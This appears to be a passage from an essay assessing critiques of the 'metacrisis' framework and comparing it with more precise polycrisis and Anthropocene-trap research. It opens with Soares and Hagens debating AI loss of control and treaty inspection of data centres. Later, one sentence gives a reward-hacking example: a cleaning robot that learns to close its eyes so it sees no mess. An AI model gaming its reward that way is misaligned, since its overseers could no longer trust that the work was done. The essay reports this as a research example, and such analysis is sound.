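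A clearer disagreement emerged when Hagens spoke with Soares on The Great Simplification in November 2025. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, separates alignment into three problems: whether the people in charge want something good, whether they are wise enough to ask for it, and whether they can make an AI that does what they ask. Schmachtenberger and Hagens put most weight on the first two. Soares thinks developers cannot yet solve the third, so even a wise and well-meaning developer could lose control of an AI.

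Hagens told Soares that "the core issue is governance" and that the real bottleneck is the human drive to outcompete others. He said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if he could be sure everyone else would, but he could never be sure. Soares agreed that company heads are in a prisoner's dilemma, but he did not think the dilemma fully binds the whole world, because national leaders have the power to stop the companies. He thought they hadn't done so because they didn't yet understand the danger.

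What leaders do once they understand the danger could help to decide between Soares and Hagens. Signing a treaty would favour Soares, while continuing to race would favour Hagens. Neither the US nor the Chinese government joined the company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026. This slightly favours Hagens, but nobody outside those governments knows how dangerous their leaders believe AI to be.

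Soares also has much more faith in existing institutions. He credits technology with many of civilization's benefits and expects humanity to muddle through any problem that doesn't kill everyone at the first mistake. He wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, which he thinks need not be more intrusive than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that train leading models use as much electricity as a city, so he thinks inspectors could monitor them more easily than uranium enrichment.

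Such inspections could give each side the assurance that Hagens says is missing, but they might not work forever. Soares points out that a human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, so AI will probably not always need such enormous data centres. As training came to need less hardware, inspectors would have to watch many more places, and smaller groups could break the treaty unnoticed.

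## Is the framework too vague to test or use?

Critics who call the metacrisis vague are making at least five different complaints:

- The key words change meaning from one writer to the next, and sometimes within one argument.
- The supposed cause is so broad that almost any event seems to confirm it.
- The theory doesn't rank the dangers.
- It doesn't tell anyone what to do.
- Its jargon hides ideas that are ordinary or old.

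Answering one of these well may not help with the others. A government could have a clear definition, for example, and still not know which danger to work on first.

### A cause that covers too much

Much of the detailed criticism appears in the comments under the Effective Altruism Forum dialogue between Amina and Diego. A reader called Thom agreed with Diego that people can destroy themselves more easily now that technology has made them more powerful and the world is more interconnected. But Thom thought Diego had not shown that our culture is too immature to manage this power. Governments have cooperated to limit nuclear proliferation, ban chemical weapons and phase out CFCs. Perhaps they already have the right tools and only need to strengthen them.

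Thom also objected that Diego's "culture" includes assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of the world, although Diego argues only that certain assumptions do harm. A society's values probably affect its survival more than its symbols do. Such a broad definition also makes the theory hard to refute. If two countries fail to agree on AI, a supporter can blame their values, assumptions or sensemaking, and if they succeed, the supporter can say their culture was mature enough on that occasion.

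Thom also noticed a conflict in Diego's use of history. Diego argues that our civilization will probably fall, since the Babylonians, Romans, Mongols and Ottomans all did. If such different cultures all fell, a new culture may not save anyone, but if culture does decide which civilizations survive, the fate of other cultures is poor evidence about ours. Schmachtenberger partly avoids this problem by blaming rivalry, which all these societies had in common. However, because they all had it, rivalry can't explain why some lasted much longer than others.

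People can also use a loosely defined term for opposite political aims. In *How do we wish to live in a fragmenting world?*, the former academic Jem Bendell finds "metacrisis" useful for pointing to a crisis in a society's basic assumptions and habits. He complains that some commentators use it to lament the decline of traditional values and economic structures that favour people like themselves. Elites may welcome this version, he says, because it doesn't challenge their power. If Bendell is right, two people could both promise to address the metacrisis and support opposing parties.

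### No ranking and no plan

Another reader of the dialogue worried that the word makes all the threats sound equally serious, when AI increasingly looks more urgent than the rest. This worry applies more to Diego than to Schmachtenberger, who singles out AI. But even he gives no estimates that would help someone divide a budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

It is also unclear what such a budget should pay for. One commenter who tried to work out what "solving the metacrisis" would involve listed four possibilities: redesigning institutions, changing how people relate to themselves and the world, combining the insights of many schools of thought, and spreading better ideas through books, workshops and social movements. These are broad enough to cover both a citizens' assembly and a meditation retreat. Another forum user, who had reviewed Game B, was 90% confident that it was unnecessarily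 vague and 85% confident that it lacked tangible feedback, meaning results that would show members whether they were making progress.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2022), in *What's a Meta For?*, argues that Game B's supporters have no real theory of change. He says that they want to jump from one civilization to another and that they neglect people at risk now. He quotes Jordan Hall saying of Game B, "I cannot define it in any finite set of statements." Hall added that trying to describe it brings in the old way of thinking. This protects the idea from criticism, but also means nobody could tell whether a community had achieved it. Rushkoff is less fair to Rutt, whose plan for settlements that try different rules is gradual and fairly specific.

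Even a clear plan would face what a commenter in another forum discussion called a catch-22. Reformers need institutions that work well to change anything, but according to the theory, institutions don't work well. The commenter suggested supporting the groups that still function and building more of them, which a donor could at least do.

### One solution or several?

One reader also objected that a single solution to five problems is less likely to exist than five specialised solutions, and added that extremely effective ideas are often specialised.

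Suppose five separate programmes each have a 60% chance of removing one danger, while a general reform has a 10% chance of removing all five and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, the programmes will remove three dangers and the reform only half of one. But the programmes have about an 8% chance of removing all five, slightly less than the reform's 10%. The reform is the better choice only if one remaining danger would be about as bad as five. Schmachtenberger believes something close to this, since he thinks many separate routes lead to collapse. Someone who thinks each danger removed makes the world substantially safer should prefer the programmes.

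### Old ideas in new words

Thom accused many writers on the metacrisis of "self-absorbed obscurantism", but later conceded that this might have been a bit mean. A reader objected more specifically that the metacrisis is not a new concept. The reader's anarchist friends also talk about changing whole systems, moving beyond competition and finding better measures than economic growth, but they call the problem capitalism. *Metacrisis* reports a similar objection from Marxist critics, who think "polycrisis" gives too little weight to capitalism.

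Schmachtenberger's theory overlaps with anti-capitalism, because he also blames companies that profit by passing costs on to other people. But his theory also covers rivalry without capitalism. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and largely drained the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. An anti-capitalist could answer that the Soviet Union's rivals were capitalist, though that may explain the weapons better than the irrigation. An old idea can still be correct, so the complaint matters mainly because people who don't recognise the idea may miss what others have learned about it, including which remedies have failed.

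### What the replies answer

Diego admits that the movement is still working out what the problem is. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about definitions, since researchers often refine their terms as they learn, but a weaker answer to the complaint about action, because people would still have to wait for a plan. It also fits badly with the confidence of Schmachtenberger's founding text, since people in a field too young to agree on its problem can't yet know that civilization will "inexorably self-terminate".

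Supporters also argue that narrow definitions can hide interactions between crises. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments spent heavily to protect jobs and businesses, which contributed to inflation. A health ministry that counted only infections would have missed that. The example is a good reason not to study each danger entirely on its own, and it partly answers Thom's objection to bundling unlike things. But, like other evidence that crises interact, it isn't evidence that they share a cause.

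Thom doubted that modern life had caused a mental health crisis, because mental health is so hard to compare across time and cultures. The dialogue's author agreed that no study had settled the question but said the claim felt true from personal experience. Experience is a good source of ideas to test, but it can't settle which idea is right, because an anarchist may feel just as sure that capitalism is the cause, and a post-liberal theologian that liberalism is.

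When Amina complains about the jargon, Diego says it reminds him of his first encounter with effective altruism. He could also have compared it to AI safety. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and others were writing about "friendly" AI without any way to test their ideas on a real system. In 2016, Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned some of these worries into problems that engineers could study. For example, researchers could build a cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, and check whether it learns to close its eyes.

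This history is a strong reason not to dismiss an idea because its first version was vague. But AI safety became more exact because people turned its ideas into experiments. One of Diego's sympathetic critics recommended doing the same for the metacrisis, with more mathematics and fewer dialogues. Some supporters doubt that their work can be measured at all. One, who was involved in a project to make the media tell the truth, admitted having no idea how to measure its success.

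### Five claims that could turn out to be false

A commenter on a related post asked what evidence would be more likely if a root cause existed than if it didn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that rivalry is the root cause of most global dangers, and then a war pushes up food prices. If this was 90% likely whether or not rivalry is the root cause, it should not change their confidence, however dramatic it was. An event that was 60% likely if rivalry is the root cause and 20% likely if it isn't should raise their confidence from 50% to 75%.

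Schmachtenberger's theory can be restated as five claims that would allow this kind of test:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Solving one danger without changing incentives usually raises another | Most past solutions, from a list drawn up in advance, created no new danger of similar size |
| Developers take less care when rivals are close behind | They spend as long on safety tests when a rival is weeks behind as when it is years behind |
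| Rivalry is a common cause of most global dangers | When rivalry eases, only the dangers most directly connected with it shrink |
| Making companies pay for all the harm they cause works better than separate rules | Countries that try this reduce harm no more than countries with a rule for each kind |
| Careful groups lose out unless incentives change | Careful companies keep their customers for many years against careless rivals under the same rules |

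The claim that past solutions usually created comparable new dangers would be fairly easy to test. If "usually" means at least 60% of the time, researchers could examine 20 solved problems. Finding that only four of the solutions had created such a danger would be strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 60% and the cases were independent, the chance of finding four or fewer would be about one in 3,000.

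The researchers would have to judge the size of each new danger. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its eradication let governments stop vaccinating, so most people now have no immunity, and a laboratory leak or deliberate release could be disastrous. So far, this new danger has been much smaller than the disease was. Counting it as a full replacement for smallpox would make the theory seem better supported than it is.

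According to *Navigating polycrisis*, studies of past environmental crises tend to focus on the same few famous collapses, and their findings rarely apply to other regions and periods. A fairer test of the framework would also include societies that survived similar pressures.

The end of the Cold War offers a rough test of whether rivalry is a common cause of nuclear and climate danger. As tension between the superpowers eased, the number of nuclear warheads fell sharply, but the world's carbon emissions were higher in 2000 than in 1986. This suggests that the two dangers have largely separate causes. Schmachtenberger could reply that economic competition grew as military competition declined. That may be true, but to make the theory testable he would have to say in advance which kind of rivalry drives which danger. Otherwise supporters can always find some rivalry that was growing at the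 time.

None of these tests can show whether an unreformed civilization has to end, because that could happen only once. One supporter on the forum forecast a 50% chance that civilization would permanently lose its advanced abilities within 30 years. That is about 2.3% a year, roughly thirteen times Ord's estimate of existential risk. The forecast is specific, but even 30 years without such a loss would be weak evidence against it. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely would then give Ord's about a 65% chance of being right.

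### Polycrisis research

Polycrisis researchers have already made part of the subject more precise. *Understanding polycrisis*, a review of the field, treats the Cascade Institute's definition as detailed. Under that definition, the entangled crises must affect several global systems and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. A crisis here is a sudden event, or series of events, that seriously harms many people in a fairly short time.

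Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) applies the institute's distinction between slow stresses and sudden triggers. In terms of the marble in a bowl, a stress makes the bowl shallower and a trigger knocks the marble. The stresses before the 2008 financial crisis were that banks had bought huge amounts of debt based on overvalued houses and had become dependent on one another. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. A similar collapse might have done much less damage to a less stressed system.

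The model also allows for several kinds of connection between systems:

- A stress can affect two systems at the same time, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and the economy.
- A trigger can do the same, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of both energy and food.
- A stress in one system can produce a trigger in another, as when a warming climate drives wild animals closer to people and a new virus crosses over.
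- Two crises can keep making each other worse.

A shared stress is a modest version of Schmachtenberger's common cause, because researchers don't have to assume that one stress explains everything. They can measure a stress over time and check whether the systems it affects become more fragile. An earlier list by the Cascade Institute had twelve stresses, and the 2025 report has fourteen. That change doesn't undermine the model, since researchers can add or remove a stress without changing what "stress" means.

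The institute wrote the report for the financial industry, which wants to know which systems are becoming more fragile. The model can help with that but can't predict when a crisis will come, because most triggers are close to random. The model is also harder to use outside finance. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* explains that financial researchers have built many models of how trouble spreads between institutions, especially since the 2007–2009 crisis, while systemic risk assessment is much newer in other fields.

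Even a carefully defined term can change meaning as researchers use it. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a psychology paper, quotes the Cascade definition of "polycrisis" but then extends the term to gradual changes such as the spread of social media and consumer capitalism. Under the institute's own definitions, most of these would be stresses. If researchers count stresses as crises, they can no longer ask whether one leads to the other.

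Mathematics alone doesn't solve the problem either. Bertolami and Elísio (2025), in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries*, use equations from physics to connect nine kinds of social event, such as war, unemployment and pandemics, with nine measures of the Earth's condition. They give each event an arbitrary starting strength between 0 and 5, and choose numbers between −1 and 1 for the connections. An event that is increasing counts as a crisis, and two such events make a polycrisis, so a slight rise in both unemployment and inequality would qualify as one.

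The model also predicts that an exponentially growing crisis will cause exponentially growing damage to the Earth. This follows directly from its equations, in which the strength of the crisis sets the acceleration of the damage. To learn anything about the real world, researchers would have to estimate the connections from data and then test the model on events they had not used to build it.

### Anthropocene traps

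Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, come closer to Schmachtenberger's subject. They compare modern societies to seabirds that eat plastic because it resembles food. Behaviour that once helped becomes harmful when the surroundings change. Their "Anthropocene traps" are named after the period in which human activity has come to dominate changes to the planet. To qualify, a trap has to meet three conditions:

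- It began as something useful.
- It harms human well-being worldwide, or researchers expect it to.
- Some mechanism makes it harder to escape once the trap has closed.

Staff at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a Swedish research institute, suggested important global processes, and a smaller group proposed traps and narrowed them down in workshops. The final list has fourteen traps, including climate change, international conflict, misinformation and short-term thinking. Nuclear weapons come under a trap called "existential technology", and AI comes under "technological autonomy", the risk that people will rely on automated systems that stop serving their needs.

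The researchers then chose at least one indicator for each trap and placed each trap in one of four phases. In these phases, a trap begins, spreads around the world, does harm that people fail to notice, and finally becomes very hard to leave. They judged that twelve of the fourteen traps could already be in the last phase. Technological autonomy was one of the two exceptions, which would mean people still have a better chance of avoiding it than of escaping most of the others.

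Three of the authors also rated how each trap affects each of the others, across 182 pairs. They judged that one trap worsened the other in 45% of the pairs and eased it in 3%. This supports the view that global dangers often reinforce one another, but not the slogan that everything is connected, because in about half of the pairs one trap had no overall effect on the other.

The ratings also provide a way to rank the dangers, which Diego's critic wanted. International division, short-term thinking, overconsumption and technological autonomy each worsen eight of the thirteen other traps, more than any other trap does. This gives some support to Schmachtenberger's view that AI amplifies other dangers. However, the count doesn't measure how much harm each connection does, and one that greatly raises the chance of nuclear war could matter more than the other seven combined.

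Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step, and it depends heavily on their judgement. The people who rated the connections had also helped to develop the theory, and a trap can qualify because of harm that researchers only expect. Outside experts who had not seen the theory could rate the same pairs. If their ratings differed widely, the 45% would mostly reflect one group's opinions.

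The phases should also lead to predictions. Dependence on fossil fuels is in the third or fourth phase, and dependence on AI is in the second or third. If countries found it easier to give up fossil fuels than to limit their reliance on AI, that would be evidence against the order of the phases or how the researchers applied it.

### What precision costs

The more exact theories leave out much of what worries Schmachtenberger. The Cascade Institute defines a crisis as sudden and unstable, so a secure dictatorship would not count as one, and authoritarian control falls partly outside the institute's subject. Its researchers accept that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering because they were stable. A single AI system that kills everyone also falls partly outside the subject, since a polycrisis requires several crises.

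The traps cover a wider range of problems, including nuclear weapons and AI. But the researchers measure well-being by income, health, food and how satisfied people say they are. A society could score well on all of these and still have lost the shared sense of meaning that Stein and Rowson think is central. Stein and Rowson would have to find ways to measure that loss themselves, or accept that this kind of research won't cover their part of the theory.

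More exact research doesn't always lead to more specific advice. Søgaard Jørgensen concludes in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran* (2026) that societies need the ability to "respond, to adjust, and to transform", which gives a minister little to act on. Cascade researchers offer more practical suggestions: protecting food supplies against harvests that fail in several regions at once, keeping communications working when power grids or satellites fail, and restricting the illegal wildlife trade to make new pandemics less likely. A government could start on any of these now, without first ending the rivalry between states.
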